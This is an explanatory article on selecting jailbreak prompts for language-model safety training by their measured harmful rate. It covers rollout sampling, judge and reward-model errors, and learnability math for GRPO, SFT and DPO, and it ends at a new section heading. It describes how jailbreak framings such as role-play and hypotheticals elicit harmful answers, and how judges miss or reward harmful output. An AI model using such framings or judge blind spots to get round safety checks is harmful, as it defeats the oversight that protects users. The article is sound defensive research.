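# Selecting adversarial prompts for safety training by model success rate

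## What is a prompt's success rate, and how is it measured?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request will sometimes comply if the same request is framed as a role-play or a hypothetical, or if the user claims to have a particular profession. An adversarial prompt, or "jailbreak", is designed to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Automated methods now produce tens of thousands of these prompts, more than a developer can sensibly train on, and many don't work on the model in question. One common way to choose among them is to try each prompt on the model several times, count how often it works, and train on prompts whose success rates fall within a chosen range.

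### The training loop

The developer starts with a pool of adversarial prompts and a target model, which is the model being attacked and trained. The target model answers each prompt several times, and each answer is called a rollout. Language models normally draw each next word at random from a probability distribution (a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is), so the same prompt may get a refusal on the first rollout and a harmful answer on the second. A judge, usually another model, labels each rollout as harmful or not. The developer uses these labels to select prompts, trains the target model on them, and may then repeat the process.

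The update can take several forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given safe response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers during training and receives a reward for each. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The methods differ in which prompts they can use. SFT on the target model's own responses needs at least one safe rollout, and DPO on its own responses needs one safe and one harmful rollout. GRPO can compare rollouts only if they don't all earn the same reward.

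A typical pool is WildJailbreak, which Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They extracted about 105,000 uses of attack tactics from logs of ordinary people's conversations with chatbots, then clustered them into about 5,700 distinct tactics. Language models rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly drawn tactics each, and two filters removed rewrites that were off topic or no longer posed a risk. The dataset holds 262,000 pairs of prompt and response in four partitions: 50,050 plainly worded harmful requests, 50,050 plainly worded harmless requests that resemble them, 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts, and 78,706 harmless prompts worded like attacks.

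The benign half is meant to prevent over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model from 2023 on general instructions plus only the harmful partitions, it refused 54.4% of the adversarially framed benign prompts in their test set. When they included all four partitions, the model refused 1.6%.

### Harmful rate and attack success rate

A prompt's harmful rate, p, is the share of its rollouts that the judge labels harmful. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 rollouts per prompt at temperature 1 and counted a rollout as harmful when at least two of three judges labeled it harmful. A prompt with 16 harmful rollouts therefore has a measured p of 0.25. The measured p depends on the model, the temperature and the judge as well as the prompt.

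Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts in a test set that draw harmful responses. Gupta and colleagues measured their finished models' ASR on held-out prompts with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Each prompt then gets a single fixed answer, so individual prompts have no success rate of their own.

If each prompt gets one random try, the expected ASR of a set is the mean of its prompts' harmful rates. Very different sets can therefore have the same expected ASR. It is 20% for a hundred prompts that each work one time in five, and also for a set of twenty prompts that always work and eighty that never do. A developer who needs prompts with mixed results would find them only in the first set.

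Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured such a distribution. They generated 384 distinct attacks and ran each one 50 times against a randomly seeded target, using OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) as attacker, target and judge. They call an attack's long-run success rate its "discoverability". Most of the attacks had rates near zero, and another group had higher rates. A single try misclassifies many attacks, since one with a low rate occasionally succeeds and one with a high rate occasionally fails. To test whether the extra trials helped, Freenor and colleagues gave an optimising model pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different rates and asked it to improve the instructions of the model that writes the attacks. The attacks improved more than they did when the pairs came from single tries. This experiment was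 about improving attacks rather than safety training, but the rates provide the same information for both.

Many papers also count a prompt as successful if any of K rollouts is harmful, which causes more confusion. If each rollout has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 0.01 and K at 392, the number of tries used in one published attack, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked through that case and then reran the experiment on Llama 2 models. One-try ASR stayed near 0.2 across most temperature settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperature lowered the success rates of many prompts but raised those of many others from practically zero to slightly above it, which was enough to produce more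 prompts with at least one success in 49 tries.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports the same increase, much of it between small and moderate numbers of rollouts. A headline ASR close to 100% can therefore come from a pool where nearly every p is tiny, so it can't replace the individual rates for choosing training prompts.

"Success rate" has different meanings in research on attacks and research on reasoning. In work on attacks, it measures how often the attacker succeeds, so a high rate marks a prompt that the model handles badly. Research on training models for mathematics and other reasoning uses it for the share of the model's answers that are correct, so a high rate marks an easy problem. "Pass rate", the share of rollouts that earn the reward, can be used in both fields. It is the share of correct answers in reasoning and 1 − p in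 safety training. The hardest adversarial prompts have the highest harmful rates and the lowest pass rates.

### Ways to choose, and why a choice is needed

Once every prompt has a rate, the simplest rule is to sort by p and train on the prompts with the highest p first, since these are the hardest. Another rule keeps a middle band of prompts, with p well away from 0 and 1. The usual argument for the middle band is that p(1 − p), which researchers call learnability, peaks at p = 0.5. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu et al., 2025) applies a rule of this type to reasoning problems, picking the prompts whose estimated success rates are closest to a target of around 0.5. A curriculum runs from easy to hard, so prompts with low p come first. Random choice ignores the rate and needs no sampling to estimate it, so any other rule has to beat random choice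 to justify the extra sampling.

Gupta and colleagues published counts that show a random draw from a large pool is wasteful. They sampled 5,000 prompts from the adversarial harmful partition of WildJailbreak and ran them against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model Meta released in 2024.

| Measured harmful rate (64 rollouts) | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 (never harmful) | 2,607 |
| above 0, below 5% | 741 |
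| 5–10% | 502 |
| 10–20% | 339 |
| 20–40% | 370 |
| 40–60% | 197 |
| 60–80% | 124 |
| 80% or more, below 100% | 115 |
| 100% (always harmful) | 5 |

More than half of the prompts never succeeded, and two thirds had success rates below 5%. Only 197, about 4% of the sample, fell in the band around one half. If we assume each prompt's rate is the midpoint of its band, the average p over all 5,000 is about 0.10. If a developer trained on 1,000 of these prompts chosen at random, about 520 would be prompts that had never made the model fail.

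Gupta and colleagues kept the 2,388 prompts with mixed results as their eligible pool. They dropped 2,607 prompts because they produced no failures to learn from, and five because they produced no safe rollout to use as a training target. Sorting the prompts this way took 320,000 rollouts and, with three judges judging each rollout, 960,000 verdicts.

### How far off a measured rate can be

If each rollout is an independent draw that is harmful with probability p, the rate measured over K rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The table compares 64 rollouts with 8, a common group size in reinforcement learning.

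| True p | Standard error, 8 rollouts | Standard error, 64 rollouts | Chance of no failure in 8 | Chance of no failure in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 85% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

If a prompt's true success rate is p = 0.5, an estimate from 64 rollouts will usually fall between about 0.38 and 0.62, which is precise enough to distinguish a middling prompt from an easy or very hard one. With eight rollouts, the range widens to roughly 0.15 to 0.85. That is too wide to measure a single prompt usefully, but it may be enough to sort thousands of prompts coarsely.

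Even 64 rollouts measure low success rates imprecisely. A prompt with p = 0.02 has a 27% chance of showing no failures and a 36% chance of showing exactly one, so whether it enters the eligible pool is largely luck. Zero failures in 64 rollouts rules out only rates above about 4.6% at 95% confidence. The 2,607 prompts in the top row of the Llama table therefore include an unknown number that sometimes work. Gupta and colleagues report that 39% of the easier half of their eligible pool sat at exactly 1 in 64, and those prompts are hard to tell apart statistically from many in the discarded group.

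Ranking prompts by measured success rate adds another error, because noise tends to put prompts at the top whose measured rates exceed their true ones. Suppose that 1,000 prompts all have a true rate of 0.3, and that a developer measures each with 8 rollouts. By chance, about 58 of them will show five or more harmful answers, a measured rate of at least 0.625. A developer who trains on those prompts will believe that they work most of the time, although their true rate is still 0.3. The problem is worse in a pool like WildJailbreak, where prompts with low rates greatly outnumber those with high ones, so more low-rate prompts reach the top by chance.

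One remedy is to draw fresh rollouts for the selected prompts and use only the second measurement. Another is to pull each estimate towards the pool average. If the developer gives a pool average of 0.10 the weight of ten rollouts, 5 harmful answers in 8 become (5 + 1)/(8 + 10), or 0.33. The same raw rate from 64 rollouts, with 40 harmful answers, becomes 41/74, or 0.55, because it has much more evidence behind it.

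### When the judge is wrong

More rollouts shrink sampling error and do nothing for a judge's mistakes. Let h be the share of a prompt's rollouts that are really harmful. A judge catches some fraction of the harmful ones (its true-positive rate, or recall) and wrongly flags some fraction of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). As Chouldechova and colleagues set out for ASR, the measured rate settles at

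p = (true-positive rate) × h + (false-positive rate) × (1 − h).

The gap between p and h can be large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 model responses. A classifier built for the purpose had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, precision being the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. Three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94 but recalls of 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If these error rates carried over to single prompts, the classifier would give a measured rate of 0.16 to a prompt that never draws a harmful answer, and the judge with a recall of 0.17 would give the same rate to a prompt that draws one 90% of the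 time.

Gao's results will not carry over exactly, because the judges were small, their instructions were not tuned, and an outright refusal is presumably easier to label than the average item in a validation set. But judge errors can distort a selection rule based on p in a way that they don't distort a ranking of models. The rule picks out individual prompts, and judge errors are concentrated on prompts that draw odd, evasive or half-compliant answers. False alarms move a prompt up the list, so hardest-first selection tends to pick prompts with many of them.

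The pool may also contain prompts that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a published test set and judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for one of them. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A good model should answer those two every time. If the judge counts the answers as violations, those prompts get a p near 1, and training then teaches the model to refuse them.

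The crudest way to judge success is to search the answer for refusal phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that when harmful requests were repeated unchanged, every request eventually counted as a success under this check, compared with 50% when a language model assessed the content of the answers.

Majority voting is the standard defence against judge error. If three judges each err on 10% of rollouts, independently of one another, at least two of them err together on only 2.8%. But their errors are probably not independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, and compared them with the verdicts of four safety judges. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. Agreement among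 them was not much help either, because on some types of request they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. On items that all the other judges had misjudged, a judge's accuracy fell as low as 0.17. A vote among three classifiers with similar training can therefore correct an error made by one of them, but not an error they share.

The near-chance figure comes from a sample that leaves out the many easy refusals, because Schwinn and colleagues sent human labellers only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Going by the paper's counts (its printed percentages appear to be swapped), the labellers found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, about 22%. Some of the attacks also try thousands of variations and keep whatever a judge flags as harmful, which selects for the judge's false alarms.

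*ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, reports more favorable results for an automated judge, used in a system that finds and repairs safety failures. Three security researchers checked 100 of the system's prompt–response pairs and agreed with the judge on all the responses it had labeled safe and 96% of those it had labeled unsafe. ARES generates fluent prompts from a persona, a topic, a goal and a tactic, rather than searching for strings that confuse a model. WildJailbreak's prompts are closer to these fluent prompts, so judges may be more accurate on responses to them than on the responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Confirming this would require human labels on a sample of the actual rollouts, and most budgets can cover a hundred or so.

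### Failures that the reward model misses as well

A judge's errors do more damage in reinforcement learning than in ranking prompts, because the model is trained on the judge's scores. These scores often come from a reward model, which is trained on preferences between responses to rate new ones. Liang and colleagues sort failures by which component is at fault. Sometimes the target model gives a harmful answer and the reward model correctly rates it low, so further training can fix the target model. Sometimes the reward model rates a harmful text highly, but the target model would not have written it. The dangerous case is when the target model gives a harmful answer and the reward model rates it highly. A developer who measured p with that reward model would wrongly count the prompt as safe, and training on it would make the harmful answer more likely.

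ARES finds these cases with a separate judge that is not used in the later training. It first repairs the reward model on examples that model had scored wrongly, then trains the target model against the corrected rewards. In the reverse order, the target model would learn from scores already known to be wrong. A separate judge also makes sense for any selection by p, because if the judge that ranks the prompts also supplies the reward, nothing in the loop can expose its systematic errors.

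### Rates that go out of date

A prompt's harmful rate describes one version of the target model, and training changes that model. In the first round of ARES, 63.5% of the attacks exposed a failure. When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system, 4.3% did. The second round used newly generated attacks, so the two figures don't compare the same prompts, but after a drop that large, an old ranking of prompts would mostly no longer hold. Gupta and colleagues measured their rates once, on the original model, and trained in that fixed order, so later in training the recorded rates no longer described the current model.

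Pooling new results with old ones corrects an outdated estimate only slowly. Suppose a prompt produced 32 harmful answers in 64 rollouts before training, and its true rate has since dropped to about 0.1. If eight new rollouts produce one harmful answer, the pooled estimate is 33/72, or 0.46, so the prompt still looks ideal for a middle band. Developers can give the old results less weight or sample again from scratch, though sampling again takes more compute.

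### Cheaper estimates

The simplest way to reduce the number of rollouts is to sample in two passes. For 5,000 prompts, a first pass of eight rollouts each takes 40,000 rollouts, compared with 320,000 for 64 each. Only prompts that produce at least one failure go on to a second, longer measurement. A prompt with p = 0.3 does so 94% of the time, while one with p = 0.02 is usually dropped.

Most of the more elaborate methods come from mathematics training, where answers are easy to check and the success rate is the share that are correct. Several reuse the rollouts that training produces anyway. MoPPS, by Qu and colleagues, keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate, updates it from past outcomes, and chooses the next batch without additional sampling. GRESO skips prompts with a probability that depends on their past rewards. DAPO generates the rollouts without making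 a prediction, discards the groups in which all rewards are equal, and refills the batch.

Methods that learn from past outcomes have no data when training starts. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) fills this gap with results from a smaller model, which answers every prompt 16 times. These results serve as a first guess about the target model, but they count as only four observations because they come from a different model. The target model's own outcomes then outweigh the guess as training proceeds. In tests on 250 mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps had uniform rewards when prompts were chosen at random. The share was 43% with MoPPS, 41% with GRESO and 14% with ThinkPrior. Over sixteen runs, ThinkPrior produced 55% fewer such groups than the same selector without the first guess.

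Final accuracy was about the same, so the benefit is less compute. Combined with DAPO, the method cut the target model's rollouts by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381 per run. The preliminary pass took 4,000 answers from the smaller model, so it is worthwhile mainly if several runs share it.

Sha and colleagues also point out that an estimate near 0.5 may belong to a prompt with a long record of mixed results, or to one with almost no record that may turn out always to pass or always to fail. Their score averages over this uncertainty, so it ranks the prompt with the long record higher. A middle-band rule that uses only the estimated rate cannot distinguish the two prompts.

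Predicting success rates with little compute has received less attention for adversarial prompts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a small network that predicts the probability of a harmful answer from the target model's internal activations as it processes an input. The developer has to sample rollouts to train the network, but can then estimate the probability for new inputs without sampling. The paper covers models that take images as well as text. Because the network relies on the activations of one model, it would presumably need refitting as training changes that model.

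It is uncertain whether a smaller model could supply first guesses for safety, as it does for mathematics. Gupta and colleagues also ran their 5,000 prompts on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and found a very similar split, with 2,504 prompts that never worked and 8 that always did. But the totals could be similar even if different prompts worked on each model, and first guesses are useful only if mostly the same prompts work on both.

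## Why might prompts that succeed about half the time teach the most?

A prompt's harmful rate is worth measuring only if it predicts how much the model will learn from that prompt. The usual argument that it does comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. This argument is strongest for GRPO and weaker for DPO. For SFT, it supports choosing harder prompts.

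### How GRPO compares rollouts

In the simplest version of safety training, each safe rollout in a prompt's group earns a reward of 1 and each harmful one earns 0. To compute a rollout's "advantage", the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

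The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight per rollout. Suppose two of eight rollouts are harmful. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each harmful one −1.73. If seven are harmful instead, the single safe rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each harmful one −0.38.

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. This happens even when all eight answers are harmful and the model seems clearly weak on the prompt, because GRPO has no better answer in the group to compare them with.

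If a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts is mixed, with both successes and failures, is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is about 8% at p = 0.01, 57% at p = 0.1, 99% at p = 0.5, and 57% again at p = 0.9. With 64 rollouts, the chance at p = 0.01 rises to 47%. In Gupta and colleagues' WildJailbreak sample, again taking band midpoints as true rates, only about 27% of groups of eight would be mixed, so nearly three quarters of the rollouts would be wasted.

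### Reward variance

A mixed group also has to contain a useful amount of contrast, and the variance of the reward measures this. The reward is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, so its mean is 1 − p. A safe rollout lies p above the mean and a harmful one lies 1 − p below it. The average squared distance is

(1 − p) × p² + p × (1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the prompt's learnability is p(1 − p). This is half the probability that one of two independent rollouts succeeds and the other fails. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.21 at 0.3 or 0.7, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.01.

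The learnability curve is flat near the top, so a developer doesn't need to find prompts with a success rate of exactly one half. Every prompt with a success rate between 0.38 and 0.62, the usual margin of error around one half for 64 rollouts, has at least 94% of the maximum learnability.

### A model with one parameter

Variance measures disagreement among rollouts. To get from there to learning, we need to know how far an update moves p. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for a simplified model that can give only a good or a bad answer to a prompt. A single number z controls the probability of the bad answer:

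p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the probability of a harmful answer and z is its log-odds, which is 0 when p = 0.5, about 2.2 when p = 0.9, and about 4.6 when p = 0.99. A small change in z changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much, so the same small change in z changes p most when p = 0.5.

The size of the push also depends on p. Plain policy gradient, which subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, gives an average push of p(1 − p), by the same calculation as the variance above. Multiplying the two factors shows that p falls in proportion to [p(1 − p)]² per step. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so p falls in proportion to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Both rates peak at p = 0.5. With GRPO, p falls about 22% as fast at 0.1 or 0.9 as it does at 0.5, and less than 1% as fast at 0.01 or 0.99.

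The GRPO formula assumes large groups and small steps. With eight rollouts at p = 0.01, all the rollouts in most groups get the same reward, and the average push on z is only about a quarter of what the formula gives. Small groups therefore increase the advantage of prompts with intermediate success rates.

The peak at one half applies to the next training step, but training takes many steps. Rad and colleagues solved their equation for p over time, which makes it possible to compare starting points. In the time that GRPO takes to bring a prompt from 0.9 down to 0.1, it brings another from 0.5 to about 0.03. The harder prompt has improved by 0.80 and the intermediate one by 0.47, which is nearly all it had to gain. A prompt that starts at 0.99 only falls to about 0.96 in the same time. If the developer picks prompts once and trains on them for a long time, the best starting rate is therefore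 somewhat above one half but well short of 1. If the developer measures p again before every step, one half is best because only the next step matters for each choice.

### Three other arguments for the middle

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LILO* without reducing the model to one parameter. A small step along the gradient improves the average reward by roughly the learning rate times the gradient's squared length. They showed that, if certain quantities are uncorrelated, this squared length cannot exceed the reward variance times the average squared size of the parameter change that would make a sampled answer more likely.

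This is an upper bound, so a prompt with little variance can't teach much, but high variance doesn't guarantee that a prompt teaches more. Foster and colleagues also point out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the variance from the bound. In the one-parameter model, this is consistent with Rad and colleagues' finding that GRPO still learns fastest at a success rate of one half, because the second factor is itself equal to p(1 − p) and remains after the division.

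In a full network, the gradient of a prompt's average reward is p(1 − p) times how strongly the network's parameters affect that prompt's log-odds. The one-parameter model treats this second factor as the same for every prompt. In practice it will vary, and it can't be inferred from the harmful rate. A prompt with p = 0.2 may improve faster than one with p = 0.5 if its log-odds respond much more to training.

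Training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, so each update contains sampling error. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. It proves that, for N rollouts, this ratio is below 4N × p(1 − p) whenever the success rate p is below 1/4 or above 3/4. With eight rollouts at p = 0.01, the limit is 0.32, so the noise is at least three times the signal.

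The theorem covers only the two ends of the range, so it shows that extreme prompts are poor but not that one half is best. The preprint carries a notice, dated 5 September 2025, that it contains an issue under investigation and its results may change. The one-parameter model offers a partial check. If the exact mean reward is subtracted, the ratio in that model is N × p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)², which stays within the theorem's limit throughout the range the theorem covers. The ratio grows without bound as p approaches one half, where a safe and a harmful rollout change z by exactly the same amount, so sampling adds no noise. This suggests that the claim is sound in the simplest case, but it doesn't validate the proof for a full network.

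The third argument has a weakness that matters for choosing between intermediate and harder prompts. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) considered training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best model under this penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled. They concluded that this model's distance from the starting one on a given prompt, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions), is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This lower bound is largest when the success rate p is one half.

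Their proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1, meaning that the penalty is strong compared with the reward. In that case the expression is a good approximation to the distance. With a weaker penalty it is neither an approximation nor a lower bound. The paper also gives the exact formula for the distance, which produces these values when β = 0.1:

| Harmful rate p | Exact distance | p(1 − p)/(2β²) |
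|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The exact distance peaks at p = 0.58 when β = 1 and at p = 0.90 when β = 0.1. By this measure, a weak penalty favours hard prompts, because a model that nearly always answers harmfully has further to go. But GRPO covers that distance slowly when safe rollouts are rare. The argument therefore supports avoiding prompts with p near 0 or 1, where the distance approaches zero, better than it supports targeting p = 0.5.

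Bae and colleagues also analyze rewards that aren't pass or fail. If the reward is a score that follows a normal distribution, the distance is exactly the variance divided by 2β², for any β. A developer who uses a reward model's scores could therefore rank prompts by the variance of those scores, without first sorting them into harmful and safe.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All of this assumes accurate rewards. Rad and colleagues also analysed a judge that errs at fixed rates. In safety training it can miss a harmful answer and reward it, or raise a false alarm and withhold the reward from a safe one. They summarise the judge with a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

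J = 1 − (miss rate) − (false-alarm rate).

A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge that guesses at random has J = 0. With GRPO, the fall in p per step is proportional to

J × [p(1 − p)]² / √(v),

where v is the variance of the rewards that the judge actually gives. As long as J is positive, training lowers p, but more slowly. At J = 0 the updates average out to nothing, and below 0 they make harmful answers more common. In a test on programming problems with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and collapsed when J was −0.1.

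If the judge misses harmful answers at the same rate as it flags harmless ones, the best difficulty stays at one half. Error rates of 10% in each direction reduce the maximum learning speed by 20%. Unequal error rates move the peak only slightly. For a judge that misses 70% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the formula puts the peak at a true harmful rate of about 0.44. For a judge that catches every harmful answer but flags 70% of harmless ones, the peak is at about 0.56.

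A much larger problem is that the developer sees only the judge's verdicts. With the judge that misses 70% of harmful answers, a prompt with a true rate of 0.44 has a measured rate of 0.13, and no prompt has a measured rate above 0.30. The variance of the verdicts is then greatest for prompts that always produce harmful answers. A developer who picks prompts by that variance would choose these, even though every "safe" verdict on them is a mistake.

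False alarms can also make a prompt that never draws a harmful answer look mixed. With the 16% false-alarm rate of the classifier that Gao tested, this would happen in 75% of groups of eight answers, and GRPO would reward some safe answers over others for no good reason. If the false alarms are random, these updates roughly cancel out. But if the judge tends to flag safe answers that discuss the topic, for example, the model will learn to say less.

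Whether missed harmful answers or false alarms slow training more depends on p. At J = 0.3 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 2.6 times faster learning with a judge that only misses harmful answers than with one that only raises false alarms. The few rollouts the first judge flags are all harmful, while most of those the second flags are harmless. At p = 0.9, learning is faster with the second judge. Rad and colleagues found in their programming experiment that rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. That finding may not carry over to safety training, because their model initially failed most of the problems, while most adversarial prompts in a pool like WildJailbreak have low harmful rates.

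The analysis also assumes that the judge has the same error rate on all harmful answers, and the same error rate on all safe ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request that its judges consistently got wrong. On such requests, J can be negative even if the judge is good on average, and GRPO would then train the model to answer harmfully.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

GRPO trains a model only on answers the model itself produces. In SFT, the developer supplies a safe answer, and this changes which prompts are most useful.

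SFT raises the log probability of the supplied answer. In the one-parameter model that probability is 1 − p, and the push on z is p, so it grows as the model answers harmfully more often. Multiplying the push by p(1 − p), as before, gives a fall in p proportional to p²(1 − p), which peaks at p = 2/3. Above that, the push keeps growing, but p falls less because it responds less and less to changes in z.

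SFT does better than plain policy gradient on hard prompts only because someone has already found or written a safe answer to each one. Suppose instead that the developer samples one rollout per prompt and trains on it only if it is safe, which happens with probability 1 − p. The average fall in p is then [p(1 − p)]², the same as for plain policy gradient. With 64 rollouts per prompt, at least one is safe 99.9% of the time at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99, all 64 are unsafe about half the time, and the developer may need to take the safe answer from elsewhere.

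DPO weights each pair of a safe and a harmful answer by how much the model's preference for the safe one has grown since training began. At the first step nothing has changed, so every pair has a weight of one half, whatever the prompt's harmful rate. As training proceeds, pairs that the model has learned lose weight and the others keep theirs. SFT instead weights examples by how likely the safe answer is now.

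The harmful rate p still affects DPO by changing how often the developer's rollouts form a usable pair. Two random rollouts include one harmful and one harmless response with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at 0.1 or 0.9. If the developer draws two rollouts per prompt and discards pairs of the same kind, the average fall in p at the first step is again proportional to [p(1 − p)]². With many rollouts per prompt, nearly every intermediate prompt yields a usable pair, and this effect disappears.

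The table illustrates one step of each method in the one-parameter model. Learning rates differ between methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The GRPO values assume large groups, and the DPO values are for its first step, with its strength setting at 1.

| Method | Push on z at p = 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 | Fall in p at p = 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.09 / 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.008 / 0.063 / 0.008 |
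| GRPO | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.027 / 0.125 / 0.027 |
| SFT on a supplied safe answer | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.125 / 0.081 |
| DPO | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.045 / 0.125 / 0.045 |

Over many steps, SFT makes fast progress on hard prompts and slow progress on easy ones. In this model, SFT takes about 6 units of time to lower p from 0.99 to 0.5, and about 103 to lower it from 0.5 to 0.01. GRPO takes about 20 units for each of these drops.

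The simplified model is least realistic for SFT. It treats all safe answers as one, which implies that a language model that is already safe 90% of the time has little left to learn. But SFT trains on a particular safe answer, and even a very safe language model may give that exact text a tiny probability. SFT will then keep pushing the language model towards the wording of the supplied answer long after the harmful rate has dropped to zero. Using the language model's own safe rollouts as the supplied answers probably reduces this effect, because they already have a fairly high probability.

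### Attacks the model hasn't seen

The formulas so far describe how much a prompt's own harmful rate falls when the model trains on it. A developer cares more about attacks outside the training set. Foster and colleagues note that training on highly learnable questions doesn't always improve test performance, in part because reasoning models do much better on the questions they trained on than on new ones.

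*LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard approximation in which a small training step on example A reduces the loss on example B by approximately the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. Training on A therefore helps with B if the gradients point the same way, has no effect if they are at right angles, and does harm if they point in opposite directions. *LearnAlign* scales each gradient to length one, multiplies it by the example's p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that example, and selects the examples that align best, on average, with the whole training set.

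The same reasoning changes how to read the table. The push on z carries over from a training prompt to an unseen attack, scaled by how similar the two prompts' gradients are, but the fall in the training prompt's own p does not. With GRPO, a prompt at p = 0.1 or 0.9 lowers its own harmful rate only 22% as much as a prompt at 0.5 does, but has 60% as much effect on a similar attack. DPO pushes equally hard at every p on the first step. With SFT, the push at 0.9 is nearly twice the push at 0.5, so the theory favours the hardest prompts for transfer to new attacks, provided a safe answer is available.

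Similarity can easily outweigh these differences. Two prompts have a similarity of 1 if their gradients point in the same direction and 0 if their gradients are perpendicular. With GRPO, a training prompt at p = 0.1 with a similarity of 1 to a new attack shifts that attack's log-odds by 0.30, while a prompt at p = 0.5 with a similarity of 0.5 shifts them by 0.25. The second prompt would rank far higher on learnability alone.

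The same approximation applies to harmless requests. If the changes that make the model refuse an attack also make it refuse a similarly worded benign question, a larger push increases over-refusal as well as safety. The value of p(1 − p) does not distinguish a prompt that teaches the model to recognise harm from one that teaches it to refuse anything phrased as a role-play.

Rad and colleagues found that learning speed also depends on how many kinds of good and bad answer a prompt allows. If the model has five equally likely ways to answer safely and five to answer harmfully, p falls a fifth as fast as it does with one of each. GRPO also concentrates on whichever good answer was most common at the start and gradually drops the others. In safety training, a model that usually refuses flatly, and only sometimes explains or offers a safe alternative, could end up refusing flatly every time.

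The success rate p counts all harmful answers equally. A prompt that draws a crude insult half the time has the same learnability as one that draws usable instructions for a weapon half the time. If the weapon prompt works only once in a hundred tries, its learnability is 4% of the insult prompt's. Under the GRPO formula, one training step on the weapon prompt would then prevent as much expected harm as one step on the insult prompt only if the instructions were about 127 times as harmful as the insult. Some harms may well be that much worse, and a developer who thinks so has to weight prompts by severity as well as by success rate.

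## Do intermediate tasks beat the hardest ones outside safety training?

Researchers have compared tasks of different difficulty mainly in mathematics training and simulated games, where success is easy to check. They measure difficulty by pass rate, which is lowest for the hardest tasks. In most of the experiments, training worked best on tasks that the model solves some of the time. In one set of experiments, it worked best on the hardest problems, but those problems also most often produced a mix of successes and failures during training.

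### Game levels that an agent sometimes solves

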